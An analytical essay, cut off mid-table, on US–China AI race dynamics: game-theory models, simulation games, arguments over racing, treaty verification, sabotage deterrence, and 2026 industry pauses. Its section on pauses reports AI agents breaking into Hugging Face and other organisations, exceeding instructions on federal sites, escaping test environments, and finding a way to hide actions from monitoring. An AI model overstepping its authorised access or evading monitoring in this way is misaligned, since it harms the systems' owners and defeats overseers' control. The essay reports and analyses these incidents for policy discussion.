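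Germany was never close to an atomic bomb. In 1942 its leaders decided against an industrial effort to build one, and late in 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress the German scientists had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project around the end of that year, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The United States tested its bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt about a German bomb in 1939, later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb".

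The second overestimate concerned Soviet long-range missiles. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of them as early as 1959. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Khrushchev's bluff backfired because he offered no proof. If the Soviet Union had shown that it was far ahead, the United States might have given up the race. Because it only claimed to be far ahead, American leaders thought they were behind but could still catch up.

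The United States had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of its build-up happened after it learned that it was far ahead. The atomic bomb project also continued after its original justification had disappeared. Both programmes should have slowed if knowing about a large gap calms a race.

By then the United States had other reasons to continue. It was still at war with Japan in 1945, and in the 1960s it wanted enough missiles to retaliate after a Soviet attack. Large programmes also have budgets and staff that depend on them. A model in which each side chooses only once can't include these reasons.

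The two cases support only the narrower claim that an exaggerated fear of being behind can start or speed up a race. They give little reason to think that correcting that fear later will stop the race, so accurate information is probably most valuable before governments commit large budgets. Outsiders' estimates of how far China is behind the United States in AI will matter for the same reason.

Two cases chosen because the estimates were wrong can't show how often accurate information prevents a race, since races that never start attract little attention. The missile race is also an imperfect comparison with AI because, after the early tests, it mostly involved building more of a known weapon rather than skipping precautions to invent a new one.

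Emery-Xu and colleagues also give an example of a close race that became public. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States hurried its own programme, failed in a December attempt, and succeeded in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, kept its nuclear weapons secret and avoided setting off a regional race. Both examples fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they are weaker evidence than cases chosen in advance.

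### Role-playing an AI race

No AI race between governments has yet played out to the end, but simulation games offer a rough substitute. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play the leaders of the United States, China and AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. They develop technology, make policy and negotiate while trying to build AI that would radically transform society.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. An independent party conducted structured interviews with the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

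Players usually ended up racing. Those who ran companies often stressed safety to governments while giving it low priority internally. Cooperation usually needed intervention from above, such as nationalisation or a partnership between government and companies. Even when players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they struggled to trust one another and often lied.

Secrecy didn't last in the games. Theft of trained models or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events, and several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. When a race split the players into national blocs, the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. But the games that ended well almost always involved coordination.

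These findings can help identify what might go wrong with an agreement. They suggest, for example, that inspectors should check what a company spends on safety, not just what it tells the government. But we can't use them to estimate how likely real leaders are to cheat. The designers built the game around a race and intended it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so frequent races and crises are not surprising. The players also weren't risking their careers or countries. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one, so it is doubtful that they could accurately play the leaders of China.

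The evidence also comes from the facilitators' recollections rather than a count of what happened in each game. A better test would randomly assign groups to receive reliable information about their rivals' progress, about their rivals' safety work, or about neither.

### Which disclosures help

The Armstrong and Emery-Xu models deal with information about capability. Information about precautions has a different effect, most clearly when capability information does the most harm.

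In the earlier example of two level countries, with an enmity of 0.9 and *m* at 5, each chooses a safety level of 44%. The formulas of Emery-Xu and colleagues imply that if one country could prove it was committed to complete safety, its rival's best response would be to raise its own safety to 81%, because the rival could be much more careful and still be the likely winner. The chance of disaster would fall from 56% to about 14%. If the rival instead expected the other country to take no precautions, it would cut its own safety to 26%.

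The careful country also gains from being able to prove that it is careful. It would win only 28% of the time, but its expected payoff would rise from 0.24 to 0.34 because a safe win is worth much more. Its rival's payoff would rise further, to 0.61, so each would prefer the other to commit first. The same temptation to go second appears in *Racing to Ruin*.

This result isn't in the article and depends on its assumptions, but it suggests that governments and companies could publish evidence of their safety work even when a race is close. It matters less whether the leading AI companies hide how close they are, because their public models score nearly the same, so each company already has good reason to think its rivals are near.

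If companies agree on a maximum speed of AI progress, an evaluator can report whether each company has kept to it without publishing that company's scores. A full account of an unreleased model would reveal much more, including things that might frighten a rival. It may have been good for the public to know METR's finding that Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before, but a competitor could easily see it as a reason to hurry.

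Compliance reports are useful in a coordination game, but they can't make cooperation worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma. They also have to be hard to fake, because a company can truthfully describe a large safety programme while ignoring its advice, much as players did in the simulation games. Evaluators would need to see how much computing power and staff time safety work gets, and whether a failed test has ever delayed a release.

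## What strategies have been proposed for an unknown timeline?

Some strategies proposed for an unknown timeline bet on one kind of future. One is to race in case a decisive technology is close, and another is to hold back in case racing causes a disaster. Other strategies are meant to help whenever AGI arrives.

Racing and restraint can each go wrong, whether AI advances quickly or slowly. The table gives the main loss in each case, as advocates of racing and their critics see it. After each loss is an invented score for how bad it is, with 100 as the worst.

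| | AI advances quickly | AI advances slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **The state races** | Racers: an accident in a rushed final stretch (20). Critics: war, or loss of control over the AI (70) | Racers: money spent too early (10). Critics: a rival provoked into a race it wasn't running (10) |
| **The state holds back** | Racers: permanent domination by a rival (60). Critics: a rival gets ahead, but probably not decisively (30) | Racers: a shrinking lead (5). Critics: the benefits of AI come later (5) |

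Let *q* be the chance that AI advances quickly. With the racers' numbers, racing has the smaller expected loss if

20*q* + 10(1 − *q*) < 60*q* + 5(1 − *q*),

which is true whenever *q* is above one in nine. With the critics' numbers, racing has the larger expected loss at every value of *q*. If both camps settled on a 50% chance, the racers would still expect to lose 15 by racing and 32.5 by holding back, while the critics would expect to lose 40 and 17.5. Agreement about dates would change the decision only for somebody who accepts the racers' losses and considers fast progress very unlikely.

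People do differ this much about acceptable losses. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest tolerable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that a race could push officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. A 10% risk is about 33,000 times Compton's limit.

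### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known argument for racing, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He thought AGI could arrive as soon as 2027, according to the national security site Lawfare. In its chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail," he argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

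Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and probably enough to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them.

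If a century of progress takes ten years, a two-year lead is worth 20 years of military technology, which is close to the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. At that pace, a two-month lead is worth less than two years. Aschenbrenner suggests that even a lead of months could be decisive if AI rapidly improves itself. For three months to be worth 20 years, however, military technology would have to advance 80 times as fast as it did in the last century. A lead of months could also be decisive if the first superintelligences could disable an enemy's forces by hacking alone, which he considers possible.

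He doesn't assume that China is far behind. It can make chips good enough for training AI, and in a decade it built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal the algorithms, or the finished model, from poorly protected American companies.

Aschenbrenner's case is harder to dismiss because he accepts that superintelligence is dangerous. He thinks the leader may have to stop for six months at a critical point to make its systems safe, so he wants a lead of two years rather than two months. Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers need powerful models to study and to use as research assistants, so slower development would slow safety work too.

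The US government has reached a similar conclusion but has given less argument for it. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". In September 2026 Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The slogan doesn't specify when the race ends or what the prize is. The government's actions have been less consistent than its words, since it has allowed the chip company Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

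Most of Aschenbrenner's argument depends on how fast AI improves around the time of AGI, and much less of it depends on the date.

| Step in the argument | Does it require AGI to be close? |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence would defeat any rival's military | No. It requires a large and sudden gain in capability, at whatever date |
| A small lead would be decisive | No. It requires very fast progress around the arrival of AGI |
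| A lead gives the United States time for safety work | No, although a short timeline makes that time scarcer |
| The United States can finish first | Largely, because its present advantages may not last |
| The United States should start racing now | Yes, unless racing early preserves a lead that would otherwise disappear |

The last two steps can conflict. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord suggests that by 2035 American export controls could have backfired by giving China 13 years to build up its own chip industry. A leader that expects its advantage to shrink would want AGI sooner, so a long timeline gives it a reason to race, provided that racing speeds up AGI's arrival.

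### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would be decisive and argue that it undermines his conclusion. If an American project could make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or with conventional strikes on data centres. They see three ways in which a state might race without a serious risk of war:

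- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they aren't racing, and the state has no need to race either.
- It might keep the project secret. But rivals can observe the data centres, the power supply and the movements of researchers.
- Its rivals might expect to win. But then the race is close, and the leader has no spare time for safety.

The comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants for safety is also what would most alarm China. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the lead disappears. Better security could prevent that, but an attack may then be China's only way to keep up.

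Katzke and Futerman add that winning the race could destroy the democracy a country was trying to defend. If a superintelligence could defeat every foreign army, the few people controlling it could probably also overthrow their own government. Voters and courts would have little chance to prevent this if the project were developed quickly and in secret.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would start a preventive war with a nuclear power to stop something that looks harmless. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction won't risk a war over it. But that could change quickly if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. The danger of war, like the value of a lead, therefore depends more on how fast AI progresses at the end than on the year this happens.

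#### Would the winner dominate?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question the premise that Katzke and Futerman accept. A superintelligence might easily defeat an army that uses today's AI, but not one whose AI is only slightly worse than its own. Dominance would then require a very large lead, which is hard to keep because a rival can steal the leader's model, train its own on that model's outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres. If AI improves itself fast enough to create such a lead, people are more likely to lose control of it, in which case no country has won.

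They admit that none of this is conclusive. Rapid gains from better algorithms could still put one country far ahead, and AI might improve computer security enough to make model theft much rarer.

They express their argument as a series of changes to a payoff table. The numbers are one country's payoffs and are meant only to rank the outcomes.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
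|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than racers think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is worth less than racers think | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings additional benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third row. But it is still at least as good as holding back if the rival is careful, and better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should race. Restraint becomes the better choice only in the last row, and only if the country is more than one-third sure that its rival will hold back too. The conclusion therefore depends on cooperation being available and valuable, and they say that estimating its likelihood is beyond their paper's scope.

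Their conclusion could also follow from another point they mention, that human extinction may be much worse than defeat by a rival. If so, the payoff when both countries race could fall below 0, and racing would no longer be the best response even to a rival that races. This argument holds only if one country racing alone is less likely to cause a catastrophe than two countries racing each other.

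#### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers for the United States: China could overtake it, the race could start a war, and humanity could lose control of the AI. Two of the three researchers also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers aren't independent support for the same view. The newer paper applies the argument to American policy. It points out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires a government willing to spend its lead on safety, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend.

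It also disputes that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, citing research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Neither country shows the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that many leading models are openly available and that researchers still move between countries.

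This is good evidence against claims that China has already committed to a race, although a secret programme might leave few public traces. It is weaker evidence of what China will do later. Aschenbrenner predicted that China would make an enormous effort once its leaders understood how powerful AI was becoming. Rendall and colleagues fear the same outcome but think that American talk of a race could bring it about.

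### Cheating and verification

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that being a few months behind could mean staying behind permanently. Each side would be tempted to break the treaty and would expect the other to do the same. He thinks a side that cheated could reach superintelligence too quickly for anyone to stop it.

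Katzke and Futerman, who see the race as a coordination game, reply that the treaty can survive even if inspectors miss some violations. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easier to monitor than military AI in general. An arms treaty is hardest to verify when the military technology resembles the civilian version and is already widely used, because inspectors must then inspect a great deal and may learn other secrets. A superintelligence project would need exceptionally large data centres, and no economy would yet depend on its product.

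That reply works only if both governments fear the technology enough not to want to cheat. Even then, Aschenbrenner's point about speed applies, because inspectors who need a year to find a secret project would be too late if it could finish in six months.

Monitoring based on data centres may also stop working. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Suppose a dangerous project now needs 1,000 times as much computing power as a country can hide. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the country could hide the project in a little over six years. It would take 17 years if they become 1.5 times as efficient every year, and three years if they become ten times as efficient. Better chips would shorten these periods, while limits on research might lengthen them. A treaty that relies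 on finding large data centres is therefore most reliable if AGI is fairly close, but governments would then have the least time to negotiate one.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence that doesn't require a treaty. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a state that tries to build superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

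Knowing when to act is difficult because AI improves gradually, without a clear event like a missile launch. Measurements of it can also be very imprecise, as METR's were for GPT-5.6 Sol. A government that waits for clear evidence may find that it can no longer stop the project. If it estimates a 5% chance each month that sabotage will stop working, waiting six months means accepting a 26% chance of being too late. It therefore has a reason to act early, against a project that may be harmless, and its rival has a reason to hide the work or finish it sooner.

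Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge that states may be tempted to act before their chance disappears. They recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so states don't always act on this temptation.

One reply is that an unclear threshold can also make developers careful. A company that doesn't know how much progress would provoke sabotage has a reason to stay well below the likely level. Early action is less alarming if it consists of corrupting some files rather than firing missiles, because a mistake does limited damage.

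This reply holds only as long as covert sabotage works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may help projects find and fix the weaknesses that sabotage exploits. If states could stop a project only with missiles, a mistake about its progress could start a nuclear war. They also expect sabotage to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it, since algorithms and chips would keep improving elsewhere. They leave open whether states should adopt the strategy, mainly because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war.

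### Strategies for any timeline

Ord recommends planning for a wide range of dates. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. By transformative he means, roughly, AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He thinks lasting disagreement among experts should leave almost everyone with a range this broad, because they have no good reason to assume that the people who disagree with them are the ones mistaken.

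He warns against using uncertainty to justify picking whichever plausible date suits you, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt because it probably won't. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to end, because by then only crude emergency measures will be available.

Ord wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready. He also thinks that people who already work on AI risk may neglect projects that take many years, such as founding a research field or training new specialists. A book, for example, takes about five years to have much influence, and he sees a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, which cuts the book's expected value by only a fifth. He doesn't think long projects are always the better choice, because work on AI safety may matter more now, while few people do it.

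A long timeline also changes which measures make sense. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one new president, and other companies or countries may lead in AI. A plan built around today's leading companies could be useless by then.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply similar thinking to American security policy. They propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without aiming to win the race or to slow it. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

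In the terms of the race models, building resilience reduces the first-mover advantage by making it less disastrous to come second. It would help whether AGI arrived in 2029 or 2050, though defences take time to build and would be less developed at the earlier date. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, also favour resilience. But defences against a rival's weapons wouldn't stop a country from losing control of its own AI, the danger that most worries critics of racing.

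Publishing safety research is another measure that doesn't depend on the date. Rendall and colleagues argue that no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, for much the same reason. Publishing requires no inspectors or trust, but a technique that makes AI more obedient usually makes it more useful too, so some of this research would speed up the rival.

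Some argue that uncertainty about who would win is itself a reason to cooperate. Armies have often misjudged how new weapons would perform, and no government can be confident that a lead in AI would bring victory. A state that became certain it was losing might do something desperate, so resolving the uncertainty could be more dangerous than leaving it. Rivals could therefore start with measures that help both sides regardless of who is ahead, such as defensive systems and tools for checking compliance. This argument assumes that uncertainty makes governments cautious, but Rendall and colleagues point out that it can also let both sides believe they would win a war.

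### Why a portfolio beats the median date

Ord divides a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo into American presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance that AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current term and a 35% chance that this happens in the next one, where the median falls. (Kokotajlo has since shortened his timeline, so the early share would now be larger.)

Suppose a government has a fixed budget for reducing AI risk, and each measure works only if AGI arrives in the term it was designed for. Returns diminish: spending a share *s* of the budget on one term prevents a fraction √*s* of the harm in that term, so a quarter of the budget prevents half the harm. The table compares a plan for the median date with one that divides the money equally among the terms.

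| When AGI arrives | Chance | Harm prevented by planning for the median | Harm prevented by an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 0% | 50% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 100% | 50% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 0% | 50% |
| Later | 24% | 0% | 50% |
| **Average** | | **35%** | **50%** |

The median plan prevents all of the harm if the forecast is right and none of it in the other 65% of cases. The best possible division, which puts about 44% of the money into the next term and 28% into the current one, prevents only 52% of the harm on average. In this case, spreading the money at all therefore matters much more than knowing the exact probabilities.

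Hedging against an early arrival of AGI changes the best division of the budget more. If AGI in the current term would do twice as much harm as AGI later, about 61% of the budget should go to that term, even though the chance of AGI arriving then is only 28%.

These results depend on diminishing returns. If the tenth inspector were as useful as the first, and AGI were equally harmful whenever it arrived, the government should spend everything on the most likely term. In practice, a secure data centre built for 2028 may also still be useful in 2035, which favours early spending on measures that last.

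A government can divide a budget in this way, but it must either sign a moratorium or not. To make a choice like that, it has to compare the losses from each option across all the AGI arrival dates it considers possible, including unlikely ones. It can still pay for inspection technology now, so that a verifiable agreement is possible if AGI takes longer than expected.

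## What would slowing down cost, and who has tried it?

Several AI companies halted some of their training for days or weeks in 2026. Most of the halts came after the companies' own systems got into computers or networks that were meant to be off limits. Some of these companies' leaders now recommend a longer slowdown to give safety research time to catch up. The losses from such a slowdown can only be estimated, and most of the argument is about how far the United States is ahead of China.

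### Pauses after incidents

In February Anthropic made a pause less likely by rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards a more capable model needs. It dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a company that is level with a determined rival can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone. The change also removes the pledge in close races, when the pressure to cut corners is strongest.

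In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. On 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, it said it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

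OpenAI paused training again in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. But the company paused because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training restarted on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which puts its start on 20 September.

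OpenAI announced this pause five days after it began and didn't disclose its end until 23 October, three weeks after training had restarted. A rival that relied on public statements would have thought the 11-day pause lasted about a month. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the delay before rivals notice a change of speed is a major obstacle to cooperation.

The pause did produce some useful work. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their own test environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, which the company fixed before it resumed. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that during an earlier review they had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't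 verified the fixes.

A pause of this kind ends when engineers have repaired the fault, so the company can expect to lose only days or weeks. Such a pause is weak evidence that a company would give up ground to its rivals because AI as a whole was improving too fast. Condon reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge, so those pauses would also be for repairs.

OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests in which, according to Reuters, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. But a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was out in time for Epoch AI to test it on office work before the end of the year.

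### Amodei's proposal

In July, AI company employees wrote a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower improvement in AI models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He added that progress would "still seem fast".

His first reason was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which showed him what badly behaved agents could do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that within six to 12 months more powerful agents could take over large numbers of computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical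 levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei notes that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
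3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones where they can, although compliance is hard to verify.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. By then, METR's staff had been working inside the company for a month. Embedded evaluators can check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but their presence doesn't slow development.

The other companies' leaders replied quickly. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google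 DeepMind also expressed support. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg endorse different things in these replies. Amodei wants capability itself to improve more slowly, while Musk's slowdown would affect only what the public can use. Zuckerberg's example is a company that checks its own product and decides for itself when to release it.

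The companies also have money at stake. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had filed confidential draft papers for a stock market listing when Amodei published his essay. A warning about a product's power can also advertise it, and a speed limit agreed among today's leaders would help protect them from companies further behind. That might explain why Meta was less enthusiastic than OpenAI, but not why Musk, whose company is also behind, agreed at once. A slowdown would also cost the leaders revenue, so they have financial reasons both for and against it.

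The companies' later actions are better evidence of their motives. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. In a study that ended in late October, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so the company hadn't measurably slowed down. This doesn't make Amodei insincere, since he had asked for joint limits and Anthropic would lose ground by accepting them alone. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation alongside the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken.

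Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also voiced concern, writing on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

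### What governments said and did

The American government rejected a slowdown. In September Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes" and that it was leading China "by a lot". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that the United States would lose its competitive edge to China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Trump's claim weakens Johnson's warning about China, because the case for hurrying is much stronger if the lead is small.

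On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Like Amodei's first step, it brings in outsiders to check the companies, but auditing a company's controls doesn't limit how fast it develops AI.

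A few days earlier, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions. The American version describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would next meet "by November 2026", while the Chinese version calls it an "AI Dialogue" and says "in November". Neither mentions the pace of development.

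Chinese reactions to the American debate were less friendly than the summit had been. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who think both American camps aim to contain China's AI industry. Amodei had made this argument easy by insisting that no slowdown should let China overtake, and by supporting tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and measures against the copying of American models. To Beijing, his third step can look like an invitation to help preserve an American lead.

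The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said that a summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Trump said that AI needed watching but that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of it. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned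 this agreement.

The Shenzhen meeting took place by the November deadline, though it is unclear whether it was the promised exchange. Officials were still working out the details of the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says that the leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, with disputes over AI chips unresolved. By the end of November, the two countries had a way to discuss accidents, at least on paper, but they had not agreed on how fast to develop AI.

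### How far behind is China?

Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes an argument he often hears: the United States must slow down, it can't unless China does, and China won't. Whether the United States can slow down without China depends on how much of its lead it would lose, and to whom.

Some proposals would need only a little computing power and some staff time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists rules that would require companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether a model could help cause mass deaths, and tell the government if it could. Pacing would require a much larger sacrifice, and most estimates of its size start from the current gap between the US and China.

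| Source of the estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the best models | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models and the American frontier, on average | about 7 months |
| Institute for Progress | The effect of computing power alone | about 13 months |

The first two figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The others come from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, which in December published the most detailed analysis of the cost of slowing down.

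The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Some track open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include American models as well as many Chinese ones. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead to account for this, but its headline figure of six to seven months excludes those two months.

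The measured gap between American and Chinese models also depends on the test. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 put the best American chatbot 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7% ahead in February 2025. That measure used votes by people who compared two answers to the same question, and they may not notice a difference that is obvious on a week of programming work. The gap also varies by skill. Chinese labs are further behind in cybersecurity, according to Tom's Hardware, and closest in coding, according to ChinaTalk. Seven months of recent progress is about eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

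A gap measured today also reflects what Chinese companies learn from American ones. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. One method is distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September Alibaba was behind a campaign that collected 151 million exchanges with an American model. Followers can also copy published techniques, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the leader's training data for much less.

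The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated how much distillation helps Chinese labs keep up. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, judging by how ability has risen with computing power in the past. The institute estimated that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, based on limited evidence that includes experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. ChinaTalk adds these 6.5 months to the gap that Epoch observed and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely.

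The figure of 13 months for a 16-fold advantage seems plausible. It implies that a company would need about 13 times as much computing power, or equivalent software improvements, to stay on the frontier for a year. The computing power behind notable models grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithms improve about threefold, which together give a similar rate of 12- to 15-fold a year.

The value of drafting is less certain. Most of ChinaTalk's case depends on it, and the Institute for Progress had little direct evidence of it. The observed gap is about half what computing power alone would predict, but copying isn't the only possible explanation. If Chinese labs' own efficient methods account for half of that 6.5-month difference, the labs would be only about ten months behind without American help.

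### Limits on inputs

In ChinaTalk's first scenario, American companies face limits on what they can put into AI development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose much of its lead as a result, but probably not all of it.

Its main reason is that each further step in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so halving computing power loses much less than half of the progress. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The table applies this rule to different cuts. Its estimates are illustrations based on the institute's figures, not ChinaTalk's own results.

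| Share of American computing power given up | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting always recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
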